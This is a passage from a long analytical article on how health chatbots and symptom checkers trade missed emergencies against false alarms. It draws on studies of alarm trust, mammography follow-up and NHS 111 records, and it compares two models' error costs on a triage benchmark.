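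Scoring the top five suggestions also rewards long lists. The chatbot's list included the reported diagnosis for about 78% of participants. If every list had five entries, at most 16% of the entries matched it. The rest might have been sensible possibilities, but a user would still have had to choose from the list, which the Oxford participants did badly.

In a smaller Google study, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while doctors watched, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Because the study had only 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%, and people who use a chatbot alone have no doctor to step in.

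A Chinese trial comes closest to repeating the Oxford comparison. According to its registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people to compare AI-assisted searches for health information with ordinary internet searches. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't appear to have been published.

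## Trust after a false alarm: breast screening and experiments with AI advice

Someone who gets a false alarm from a chatbot may take less notice of the next alarm, even if that one is correct. Researchers who study warning systems call this the cry-wolf effect. It is a reasonable worry about health chatbots, but most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, driving simulators and breast screening, where people don't always react this way.

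Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, and it is distinct from how people act when a warning system does or doesn't give an alert. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance as the tendency to hold off as long as there is no alert. The 58-year-old with blood in his stool is complying if he books an appointment on a chatbot's advice, and relying on the chatbot if he does nothing about a sore knee because of its assurance that the knee is harmless. Behaviour doesn't always follow attitude. Gallup's survey found that some people skipped visits because of AI advice, though few users strongly trusted it.

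In the earlier example of 1,000 people with a vague symptom, 8% of the chatbot's alarms and 99.9% of its reassurances were correct. A user who knew those figures could relax almost completely after a reassurance, and would act on an alarm if an 8% risk justified a test. If the chatbot began raising more false alarms, the user would have reason to comply less with its alarms but hardly any reason to rely less on its reassurances.

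### Alarms in the laboratory

People don't separate the two so neatly. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students use a joystick to hold a drifting target steady while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no help and another had a perfect alarm. A third had an alarm that caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded needlessly but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials. The students knew in advance which way their alarm erred, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had responded correctly.

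False alarms harmed performance more than misses did. Students whose alarm tended to sound falsely took 1.69 seconds to respond when it sounded for a real failure, compared with 0.37 seconds for those whose alarm tended to miss failures. Students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds. The false-alarm group was also worse than the students with no alarm at telling real failures from normal readings.

False alarms also reduced reliance. Because their alarm caught every failure, the students didn't need to check the gauge while it was silent, but they kept checking and their steering got worse. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose alarm missed failures and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. The gap between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, since each group had only eight students. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance,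 although some other experiments have found a small one.

Unlike the neighbours in the fable, the students still heeded the alarm. They agreed with 93% of its correct warnings and about a third of its false ones, but they took longer to respond because they checked the gauge first. A chatbot user has no gauge, and checking may mean taking a day off work and paying a bus fare. People might therefore dismiss the alarm without checking, or feel they had no choice but to obey it.

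Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more harm than misses because they are easier to notice. A false alarm interrupts the user and leaves them thinking that the whole system is faulty, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the end of the trial. This can't be the full explanation, because Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite evidence that people use an aid prone to false alarms less even when both errors are equally noticeable.

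It also matters whether people can see why the alarm went off. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator, most of them with a collision warning. Two of the systems were equally inaccurate. Each sounded 17 times, but only five of those alarms marked a real danger. The other 12 came at random in one system and during traffic events that might have become dangerous but didn't in the other.

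Drivers with the random alarms rated their trust in the system at 2.5 on average, compared with 3.3 among drivers with a fully accurate system and 3.8 among those whose unneeded alarms made sense. When a real danger developed, the drivers who'd had random alarms braked less and swerved more, while those who'd had understandable ones braked even more often than drivers with the accurate system. Each group had only 16 people, and the type of system made no detectable difference in the one emergency that arose suddenly. Lees and Lee also warn that drivers might come to find even understandable alarms annoying after months of driving.

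Most people sent for tests under the English cancer rules have had the understandable kind of false alarm, since they had a symptom that needed investigating. The columnist with the changeable heart grade got one much closer to the random kind. Chatbots complicate this distinction because they can write a convincing reason for any alarm, whereas the drivers could look at the road and see what had set off the warning. A user may find a bad alarm just as understandable as a good one and keep trusting a system they shouldn't.

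### Who comes back for the next mammogram

Research on breast screening shows what people do after a false alarm about their own health. In *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024), a team led by Diana Miglioretti of the University of California, Davis analysed 3.5 million mammograms from about a million American women aged 40 to 73. About one mammogram in ten was a false positive. The researchers used medical records to check whether each woman had another screening mammogram 9 to 30 months later, and adjusted for age, race and several other differences. The rounded percentages below come from *Some Women Avoid Breast Cancer Screening After False-Positive Mammogram Results*, Winstead's article for the US National Cancer Institute.

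| Result of the mammogram | Returned for screening | Difference from a correct all-clear (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct all-clear | 77% | – |
| False alarm, extra imaging only | 75% | −1.9 points (−3.1 to −0.7) |
| False alarm, biopsy recommended | 67% | −10.0 points (−14.2 to −5.9) |
| False alarm, repeat mammogram in six months | 61% | −15.9 points (−19.7 to −12.0) |

Among women told to come back in six months after two screening mammograms in a row, only 56% returned to routine screening.

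Return to screening fell most among women whose result was "probably benign" and who had to wait for follow-up. The researchers had expected the largest drop after biopsy, because it is the most invasive follow-up. Women with a "probably benign" result typically have another mammogram after six months, perhaps a second six months later, and sometimes a third a year after that. Extra imaging usually happens within a few weeks, and women who needed only that came back almost as often as those who'd had no false alarm. A long period of uncertainty seems to discourage women from returning more than a biopsy does, although the women weren't randomly assigned to their follow-up and may have differed in other ways.

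Part of the drop may be women who are already having repeat mammograms at a clinic and don't need a routine one. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*, a Dutch study of 13,597 women with false alarms, found that about 81% returned to the screening programme, or 91% when the researchers included women having follow-up mammograms at a clinic. More than half of the apparent drop-outs were therefore still being checked. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the American study, because Miglioretti told the trade site AuntMinnie, in *Women less likely to return to mammo after false-positive results*, that women given a six-month follow-up were still the least likely to return when her team followed them for five years.

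Some groups reacted much more strongly than average. Among Asian and Hispanic women in the American study, a recommendation to return in six months lowered the chance of coming back by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the Netherlands, women whose false alarm came at their first screening had 41% lower odds of returning than women who had been screened before. An error at the start may do more harm because people have no earlier good results to weigh against it.

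Older research found the opposite for American women. *Systematic Review* (Brewer, Salz and Lillie, 2007) combined 12 studies of whether women returned for their next routine mammogram. American women were 7% more likely to return after a false alarm than after a normal result. European women were 3% less likely to return, a difference that could be due to chance, and women in two Canadian studies were 37% less likely.

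The newer American result deserves more weight because it comes from one very large set of records and covers every kind of follow-up. Wherever they could, Brewer and colleagues left out women sent for early repeat mammograms, the group with the largest drop in the later study. This exclusion doesn't explain the fall after biopsy, so practice or attitudes may also have changed since the 1990s, when researchers collected the data that counted most towards the earlier American estimate.

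A false alarm could also make some women keener on screening. In three of the six studies that asked about breast self-examination, women examined themselves more often after a false alarm. Brewer and colleagues also cite a survey in which 98% of American adults who remembered a false positive from cancer screening were still glad they'd had the test. If such a woman doesn't return, lost trust is unlikely to be the reason. She may believe in mammograms as much as ever but dread another year of waiting. The cohort study didn't record women's reasons, and Brewer and colleagues listed trust among the outcomes that still needed research.

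Returning for screening is also more like deciding whether to use a service again than like complying with an alarm. Asking a chatbot takes a minute, so someone who has had a false alarm might keep asking but stop acting on the answers.

A rough calculation shows when that would matter. Suppose one chatbot catches 90% of cancers but has given every user a false alarm in the past, while a second catches 80% and has never given anyone a false alarm. If 90% of the people the second chatbot flags see a doctor, it gets 72 of every 100 people with cancer into care. If earlier false alarms lowered the share who see a doctor by 16 percentage points, the largest drop in the mammogram study, the first chatbot would get only 67 into care. If they lowered it by 2 points, as with extra imaging, the first chatbot would get 79 into care and would be the better choice. False alarms could therefore be tolerable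 where tests are quick, but where the wait is three months, as it was for the man in the village, they could cause a more sensitive chatbot to get fewer people with cancer into care.

### When the AI and the doctor disagree

The cry-wolf effect depends on people accepting that the alarm was false, and they may not. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine they'd had a lung scan for cancer. Participants read a report that rated their lung nodule as either low risk (a 1% to 2% chance of cancer), with a repeat scan in six months, or medium risk (5% to 15%), with a more detailed scan straight away. They were randomly assigned to one of four versions.

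| Assessment in the report | Agreement with the radiologist, from 1 to 6 | Wanted the detailed scan straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | 4.57 | 37% |
| AI and radiologist: low risk | 4.55 | 37% |
| AI: medium risk; radiologist: low risk | 4.01 | 52% |
| AI: low risk; radiologist: medium risk | 4.63 | 64% |

The radiologist lost support only when recommending less testing than the AI. Agreement fell moderately, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, and participants also rated that radiologist as a worse doctor (6.82 out of 10, against about 7.5 in the other groups). Participants who generally prefer active treatment reacted most strongly. Those who prefer to avoid treatment disagreed with the radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI, but they didn't side significantly with the one who recommended less.

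The experiment measured reactions to disagreement, not to error, because nobody in it learned whether the nodule was cancer. No group had a radiologist recommending an immediate scan without any AI, so the results can't show whether a reassuring AI discouraged anyone from following that advice. The finding about alarms is still awkward for anyone who expects doctors to correct a chatbot's mistakes. If the 58-year-old's chatbot tells him he has cancer and his GP thinks it's piles, he may doubt the GP, though a clear colonoscopy would be harder for him to dismiss.

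People also say they fear misses more. In *Psychological Responses to and Acceptance of Medical AI* (2025), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, participants read about a skin-cancer check done by a human, an AI, or both together. They worried more about a missed cancer than about a false alarm, particularly when AI was involved. They trusted the human most, the combination less, and the AI least. They were also more likely to want a second opinion when the result was positive.

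That last result is sensible, but it means that people seek a second opinion on false alarms more often than on misses. Patients are therefore more likely to discover a wrong positive result than a wrong negative one, which relieves them and sends them home without asking another doctor.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, compared the two errors more directly. Their participants judged whether pictures of tissue showed an invented disease, first in 60 trials with an AI's suggestions and then in 25 on their own. The AI's mistakes were always false positives for some people and always false negatives for others. In experiments with 198 and 243 people (78 of whom had no AI help), the kind of error had no significant effect on how readily participants followed the AI.

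This is weak evidence that the direction of an error doesn't matter in medicine. The disease was made up, so participants had little reason to mind one error more than the other. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, since about 100 people faced each kind of error in the larger AI-assisted comparison. But the result does suggest that the asymmetry in the joggled-target experiment isn't a fixed feature of how people treat machines. The students in that experiment had to deal with a noise that interrupted another task, while these participants read suggestions one at a time, as a chatbot user does.

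### Which errors come to light

Patients usually learn that a cancer warning was a false alarm when a follow-up test finds no cancer. If a chatbot misses a cancer, the disease may be found a year later, when the patient may have forgotten what the chatbot said. If trust depends on the errors people discover, it could fall mainly because of false alarms, even though missed cancers are more harmful.

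The base rate would push in that direction even if every error came to light. In the example of 1,000 people, 99 would learn that the chatbot had alarmed them needlessly, and one would learn that it had missed a cancer. Nearly all complaints would therefore be about false alarms. A company that adjusted its chatbot in response to complaints would make it less alarmist, even if it then missed more cancers.

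Yet a single false alarm says very little about whether that chatbot is any good. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the chatbot is the one in the example or a useless one that flags just as many people at random. Of the good chatbot's alarms, 91.7% are false. Of the useless one's, 99% are. After one false alarm, the chance that the user has the good chatbot is:

0.917 ÷ (0.917 + 0.99) = 48%

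So it has barely moved from 50%. A miss is far more informative. Among people the good chatbot reassures, about 0.11% have cancer, compared with 1% for the useless one. After one missed cancer, the chance that the chatbot is good falls to:

0.0011 ÷ (0.0011 + 0.01) = 10%

It would take about 28 false alarms in a row to lower it that far. A user who dismisses this chatbot's misses but loses patience with its false alarms is therefore reacting more strongly to the weaker evidence against it.

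The calculation changes if the chatbot overstates the risk. If the user takes an alarm to mean a 90% chance of cancer, a good chatbot's alarms should be wrong only one time in ten, and a single clear test lowers the user's estimate of the chance that the chatbot is good to about 9%. After saying "This looks like bowel cancer", the chatbot could lose the man's trust with one clear colonoscopy. If it had told him that he needed a test but probably didn't have cancer, he would have expected a clear result.

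Misses are more likely to stay hidden in slow diseases than in emergencies. Someone wrongly reassured about an asthma attack may discover the mistake within hours. False alarms can also go undetected. If the villager never raises the money for the journey and the bleeding stops, he won't know whether he had piles or a cancer that bleeds now and then. And someone who ignores an alarm and feels better may wrongly conclude that it was false.

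Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to trust when people get no clear answer in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, published in November. None of the questions were medical. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 puzzles about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and saw the correct one.

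Across the experiments, people who got this feedback followed a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, a model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Jones and colleagues treat these two models as equally persuasive, so a model's track record made no difference when people couldn't see it.

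Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, the student felt unsure about the fifth question, and the model always argued against the student's answer. The model persuaded 95% of students if it had been right every time before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had been wrong every time. About 40% would have switched by chance. People who ask a chatbot about a new symptom are often unsure too, so they may be easier to persuade than the lower figure of 21% suggests.

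Participants generally started out trusting the model and trusted it less only as they saw it fail. If the same holds for health advice, new users would tend to believe both false alarms and false reassurances, and only the errors that came to light would reduce their trust. But the students were talking to a model instructed to persuade them, in five short conversations about puzzles with no consequences. A frightened patient might check the advice more carefully, or might not dare to disagree with it.

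Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory may be late, absent, or mixed up with other causes. All three problems are common in medicine. Most minor illnesses get better whatever the advice, so a user who follows poor advice and recovers has what looks like proof that the advice was good.

None of these studies followed people's trust in a chatbot through repeated false alarms about their own health, so the cry-wolf effect in health chatbots is a prediction from other settings. Companies could test it with consenting users by recording each alarm, what the person did, what a doctor found, and whether the person acted on the next alarm. Comparing people who had false alarms with people who didn't would be misleading, because anxious people and those with long-term illnesses ask more often and so get more alarms. A better test would randomly assign people to alarms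 with or without a stated chance of being right, then compare how the groups responded to the next alarm. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other acted on their second alarm, researchers would need about 390 people in each group who had received two alarms to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### What warnings change

Most chatbots carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), another study from November, tested whether a fuller warning would help people decide when to use chatbots for health questions. The researchers recruited 500 American adults online. A baseline group of 116 saw only the usual line. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of chatbots and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and answered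 questions about trust.

The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (0.45 standard deviations). Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how chatbots work had no clear effect. After reading the cards, people were also less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional company.

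But the cards didn't make people more confident overall about when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI did become more confident. Those who knew less had trusted chatbots more at the start, and they lost more trust without becoming more confident.

Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes straight after the warning and didn't ask anyone to decide whether to follow advice. The tissue experiments come closer to measuring behaviour. Vicente and Matute found that people told the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than people told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to copy the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. But people who were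 warned and used a faulty AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI from the start.

In triage, a general warning about AI errors gives people a reason to doubt correct alarms as well as false reassurance. Someone with crushing chest pain who has just read that chatbots make things up might wait to see if it passes. Users most need to know how many of the errors are false alarms and how many are misses, which even an exact figure such as "wrong 20% of the time" leaves out. If all the errors are false alarms, a reassurance is safe to rely on and an alarm is worth checking. If they are all misses, the user should take every alarm seriously and get a reassurance checked. None of these experiments gave people separate rates for false alarms and misses.

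## From symptom checkers to chatbots: choosing which errors to accept

Developers had to choose between missed emergencies and false alarms long before chatbots. Symptom checkers, websites and apps that ask about symptoms and suggest a level of care, have existed for more than a decade. In a 2015 test on 45 written cases, early versions made 2.8 over-triage errors (advising more urgent care than needed) for every under-triage error. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) ran the same cases through a newer set of apps and found that the ratio had fallen to 1.1 by 2020 (*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*).

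The newer apps' advice was less alarmist but no more accurate. Their median accuracy was 56%, compared with 59% in 2015, and they missed more than 40% of emergencies, up from 21%. Only eight apps appeared in both sets, though, and five of them had improved.

Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, tested 12 symptom checkers on 50 cases. They report that 51% of the advice would use more health services than national guidelines recommend, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 112 of 449 pieces of advice (25%) were more urgent than the guidelines. On both measures, about half the advice for mild cases sent people to a service they didn't need. The apps also gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 28% of emergencies, so their tendency to over-refer did not make them safe.

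The first language models leaned even further towards recommending a doctor. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and averaged the share of cases that each kind of adviser got right:

| Right answer | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
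| A doctor, but not urgently | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

These models belonged to the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, and the 10.8% comes from only two studies. The 11 newer models in *CARE-Bench* recognised 55% of self-care cases on average, or 45% with a safety prompt. Although the cases were different, the tendency to recommend a routine appointment seems to have weakened but not disappeared.

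### What NHS 111 did with the same trade-off

NHS 111 is England's telephone and online service for urgent health problems. Call handlers without clinical training use software that leads them through a set of questions. They pass about half of callers to a clinician, usually a nurse, who phones back and assesses the caller again using different software.

The clinicians usually thought the call handlers had been too cautious. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) found that clinicians lowered the urgency of 74% of 98,946 calls and raised it for 12%. Of the callers whom handlers had classed as needing care within an hour, 17% eventually received self-care advice.

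Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, then linked those calls to hospital records:

| | Call handlers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Callers judged to need care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Of those, admitted to hospital within 24 hours | 6,503 (9.2%) | 3,592 (18.0%) |
| Patients whom emergency departments later rated most urgent, but who were judged able to wait over six hours | 159 of 3,003 | 493 of 3,003 |

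The clinicians' alarms were correct twice as often as the handlers', but the clinicians underestimated three times as many of the most urgent patients. If hospital admission is the test of whether someone needed care within two hours, the clinicians raised about 47,500 fewer false alarms and missed about 2,900 more people. By that test, the handlers' approach is better only if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

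That figure is rough because many people who are admitted could safely have waited longer than two hours, and more than half of those admitted went home within a day. The comparison also favours the clinicians, because callers heard the clinicians' advice last and some went to hospital because of it. Callers who stayed at home after a clinician wrongly reassured them aren't counted among the misses.

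### Did triage fill emergency departments?

The effect of NHS 111 on emergency departments is disputed. NHS England has suggested that the service prevented more than 12 million unnecessary visits. But *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First* (MacLellan, Turnbull and colleagues, 2023) reports that 50.7% of respondents to a survey of emergency doctors said NHS 111 and similar services had increased demand, while 3.6% said they had reduced it. Neither claim settles the matter, because nobody knows where the callers would have gone without the service.

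MacLellan and colleagues interviewed 27 staff about a scheme that booked patients into arrival slots after NHS 111 had assessed them. Hospitals still put everyone into one queue and triaged them again. Some staff described the referrals as inappropriate, and one nurse said she would never rely on the NHS 111 paperwork alone.

Hospital records suggest a smaller problem. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* classed only 11.1% of 9,290 emergency department visits after a call as avoidable. But it did not count a visit as avoidable if the patient had a test or treatment that requires a full emergency department, even if the result was normal, and the figure covers only people who went. Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, found that 42% of London callers told to go to an emergency department went there next,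 while 34% had no further contact with any service in the records. Many false alarms may therefore not have led to a hospital visit, though they could still have frightened the caller.

Some callers ignore reassurance, and this can protect them. Sexton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 11% of people advised to look after themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Staff there judged 88% of them to have urgent needs, and 37% were admitted to hospital.

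The online version of NHS 111 is the closest precedent for a public health chatbot. Turner, Knowles and Simpson (2021), in *Impact of NHS 111 online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, found that phone calls did not detectably fall after it launched, while recommendations to attend emergency and urgent care rose by 4% to 7%. The study had no control group, so other changes could explain the rise. Running both services would cost more than the telephone line alone unless at least 38% of callers moved online.

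Online users were also less likely than callers to say they had fully followed the advice (67.5% against 88%), and 31% contacted no health service in the following week, compared with 16% of callers. Online users may have had milder problems, but people may also take written advice less seriously than advice spoken by a person.

### A Swedish test on past mistakes

Swedish law requires healthcare providers to report events that caused, or could have caused, serious harm. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) turned 69 reports of bad triage advice into written cases. Seven doctors entered each case into a symptom checker used by most Swedish regions. Some of the researchers work for Platform24, a digital health company.

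The checker recommended the right level of urgency in 91% of 390 valid runs, and was at least urgent enough in 94%. This is encouraging because earlier triage had gone wrong in these cases. But the researchers excluded extremely unusual cases and scored the answers against the national triage rules on which the checker is based.

The cases were also mostly emergencies, with about three-quarters of the runs requiring immediate care and none calling for self-care. A program that told everybody to seek care immediately would have scored 100% for safety and about 75% for accuracy. The test therefore shows that the checker recognises many dangerous cases, but gives almost no information about how often it alarms healthy people.

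All 25 unsafe results came from four cases. Two of these, which produced 14 of the results, described children who were unusually thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be the first sign of type 1 diabetes. Under the national rules, such a child needs an assessment within a few hours. The checker's developers chose to allow 24 hours if the child had no other warning signs, such as vomiting or confusion. They accepted a greater risk of missing a case in return for fewer urgent visits.

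### The cost of two chatbots' errors

The same choice arises with GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro. With a short safety prompt, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the urgent cases in CARE-Bench and raised false alarms in 16.5% of the others. Gemini Pro missed 37.3% and raised false alarms in 6.0%.

Suppose 1,000 people consult each chatbot and 20 of them (2%) need urgent care. GPT-5.5 would miss about 2 of those 20 and send 162 other people for urgent care they didn't need. Gemini Pro would miss about 7.5 and raise 59 false alarms. GPT-5.5 would therefore miss about 5.5 fewer people but raise 103 more false alarms, so it does less harm only if a miss is more than about 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

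The break-even point depends on the base rate. Let b be the share of users who need urgent care, m a chatbot's miss rate, f its false alarm rate and c the cost ratio. If one false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the average harm per user is:

b × m × c + (1 − b) × f

Setting the two chatbots' totals equal and solving for c gives:

break-even c = [(1 − b) ÷ b] × [(0.165 − 0.060) ÷ (0.373 − 0.098)]

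The first bracket is 199 when 0.5% of users need urgent care and 9 when 10% do. The second is about 0.38 whatever the base rate.

| Users who need urgent care | GPT-5.5, per 1,000 users | Gemini Pro, per 1,000 users | GPT-5.5 is better if a miss is worse than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 misses, 164 false alarms | 1.9 misses, 60 false alarms | 76 false alarms |
| 2% | 2 misses, 162 false alarms | 7.5 misses, 59 false alarms | 19 false alarms |
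| 10% | 10 misses, 149 false alarms | 37 misses, 54 false alarms | 3.4 false alarms |

The more cautious model is easier to justify on a hospital's website, where many users are ill, than in a general-purpose app that people also ask about colds and aching legs.

Two crude policies show how far the calculation can go. One chatbot never recommends urgent care, and another always does. With 2% of users in need of urgent care, the least harmful choice would be:

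| How many times as bad a miss is | Least harmful choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 | Never recommend urgent care |
| 5 to 19 | Gemini Pro |
| 19 to about 420 | GPT-5.5 |
| More than about 420 | Recommend urgent care to everyone |

The example assumes that the error rates would be the same among real users and at every base rate. It treats all misses as equally bad, although a missed stroke is worse than a missed kidney infection. It also treats all false alarms as equally bad, although some people wrongly told to seek urgent care did need a doctor, only less soon. It leaves out errors about non-urgent care. Gemini Pro failed to recommend any professional care in 64% of the cases that needed it, so a fuller calculation would probably favour GPT-5.5 more.

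The miss rates come from only 51 urgent rounds. Allowing for chance in the gap between those rates, the break-even point at a 2% base rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 43. CARE-Bench's answer-length limit may also have made Gemini Pro look worse than it is.

If the same share of people act on each chatbot's alarms, the break-even point doesn't change, because the benefits and harms of alarms shrink by the same proportion. It does change if people learn to ignore GPT-5.5 because of its frequent false alarms. If 90% of people act on Gemini Pro's urgent alarms, the share acting on GPT-5.5's would have to fall below 63% for GPT-5.5 to get fewer people into urgent care. That drop of 27 percentage points is larger than the biggest overall drop in the American mammogram study, so ignored warnings alone probably wouldn't cancel GPT-5.5's advantage.

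### How far to lean towards alarm

Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, argue that one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms, but there has to be a limit to how many. If a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the calculation above would favour sending every user for urgent care. No health service could work that way, because the thousandth unnecessary visit does more harm than the first. CARE-Bench cites reviews that link crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes. A false alarm can therefore delay treatment for someone else who is seriously ill, and as false alarms accumulate, the harm of a miss relative to that of another false alarm falls.

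People completed 661,987 sessions with NHS 111 Online in April 2024, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*, and about a fifth ended with a recommendation for an ambulance or emergency treatment. If as many people used a chatbot and 2% needed urgent care, GPT-5.5 would raise about 68,000 more false alarms a month than Gemini Pro and miss about 3,600 fewer urgent cases.

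NHS emergency departments had about 25 million visits in 2019–20, or 2.1 million a month. If everyone who got one of those extra false alarms went, visits would rise by about 3%. If only 42% went, as in London, the rise would be 1.4%. Even that is an overestimate, because CARE-Bench also counts a same-day appointment elsewhere as urgent care.

Most people would accept an increase of that size to catch 3,600 more urgent cases a month. It would be much harder to accept if the base rate were 0.5%, because there would be about 69,000 extra false alarms and only about 900 more urgent cases caught. Whether to lean towards alarm depends on how bad a miss is, how many users are seriously ill and how much spare capacity the hospitals have.

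Access to care also affects which model an individual should prefer. For a user with a same-day clinic nearby, a false alarm might cost half a day's wages. If she considers a missed emergency 100 times as bad as that, she should prefer GPT-5.5 at a 2% base rate, because 100 is far above the threshold of 19.

A man in a village spends ten days' wages on the same visit, so a false alarm costs him 20 times as much. Suppose a miss is also twice as bad for him, because he has fewer chances to recover from it. A miss is then 10 times as bad for him as a false alarm, and Gemini Pro looks better. But people who live far from care may not ask until they are very ill. If 10% of users like him need urgent care, the break-even ratio is 3.4 and GPT-5.5 is better again.

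Distance alone therefore doesn't determine which model would serve him better, but he would benefit from a chatbot that makes fewer errors of both kinds.

### Ways to reduce both errors

#### Asking before advising

Among changes to the chatbot itself, having it ask people about their symptoms has the best evidence. In Google's study of Fitbit users, chatbots that interviewed people were better at diagnosis than one that let the user lead. CARE-Bench provides some evidence about triage. In the public half of the test, the 11 models with the safety prompt chose the right action 58% of the time over all rounds, and 74% of the time in the last round of each case, when the patient had given all the details. Part of that gain may come from a different mix of cases, and Gemini Pro fell from 43% to 34%.

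Among the symptom checkers that Ceney and colleagues tested, those that asked more questions were clearly better at diagnosis but hardly better at triage. The number of questions accounted for 71% of the variation in how often a checker listed the right diagnosis first, but only 13% of the variation in triage accuracy.

One way to get a chatbot to ask the right questions is to take them from doctors' flowcharts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot that picks one of 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association and works through it, asking again if a reply is unclear. It handled 99.1% of 37,200 replies acceptably, but it picked the right flowchart only 85% of the time. If a typical chart takes five questions, the chatbot would pick the right one and complete it without a mistake about 81% of the time. Language models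 wrote all the patients' messages, so the chatbot could do worse with frightened or confused people.

#### Stating probabilities

Stating a probability would let users weigh false alarms against missed illness for themselves. A person told that 1 in 10 urgent alarms is correct can decide whether to pay the fare to get care. A few people in the German interviews found Ada's frequencies helpful, but no trial appears to have tested whether stated probabilities lead to better decisions about care. Many models' probabilities are also badly calibrated, so developers would have to check them against real outcomes before showing them to users.

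#### Naming the next affordable test

A home blood pressure reading worked well for Ayrin Santoso's mother, but there seems to be no trial of chatbots that suggest a cheap check before an expensive journey. In England, a cheap stool test for bowel cancer helps decide which patients need a colonoscopy, but a doctor orders it and knows what a negative result can miss. A chatbot would have to explain what a normal reading can miss, or the reading could falsely reassure the patient. The idea deserves a trial because it could reduce both false alarms and false reassurance where travel is expensive.

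#### Handing over to a clinician

The NHS 111 records are the best evidence on handover. They show that the nurses eliminated most of the false alarms but underestimated the urgency of more of the sickest patients. The nurses also differed greatly from one another, although they all used the same software. The individual clinician was a better predictor of whether the urgency would change than the patient's symptoms were.

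Clinicians don't reliably catch an AI system's mistakes either. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model gave clinicians harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. The clinicians wholly or partly followed 59% of them, though follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

A chatbot could save clinicians' time by handing over only the cases it is unsure about. In another study that Sivanathan and colleagues discuss, an AI system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the cases where its confidence was high and in 87.0% of the rest. The low-confidence group contained 82% of the completely wrong diagnoses. These results are promising, but the study excluded patients with several problems or a very uncertain diagnosis, who most need a handover. It also assessed diagnosis, not urgency.

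#### Adjusting to local access

Nobody appears to have shown that a chatbot can do this well. ChatGPT Health's choice of urgency barely changed when patients mentioned barriers to care, and CARE-Bench's answer key doesn't account for local services. Since some models respond weakly or even wrongly to stated costs, having ordinary software apply a local threshold would be safer.

Even when the urgency stays the same, a villager with signs of a stroke may need to know which hospital can treat him and whom to phone for transport.

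#### Monitoring outcomes after release

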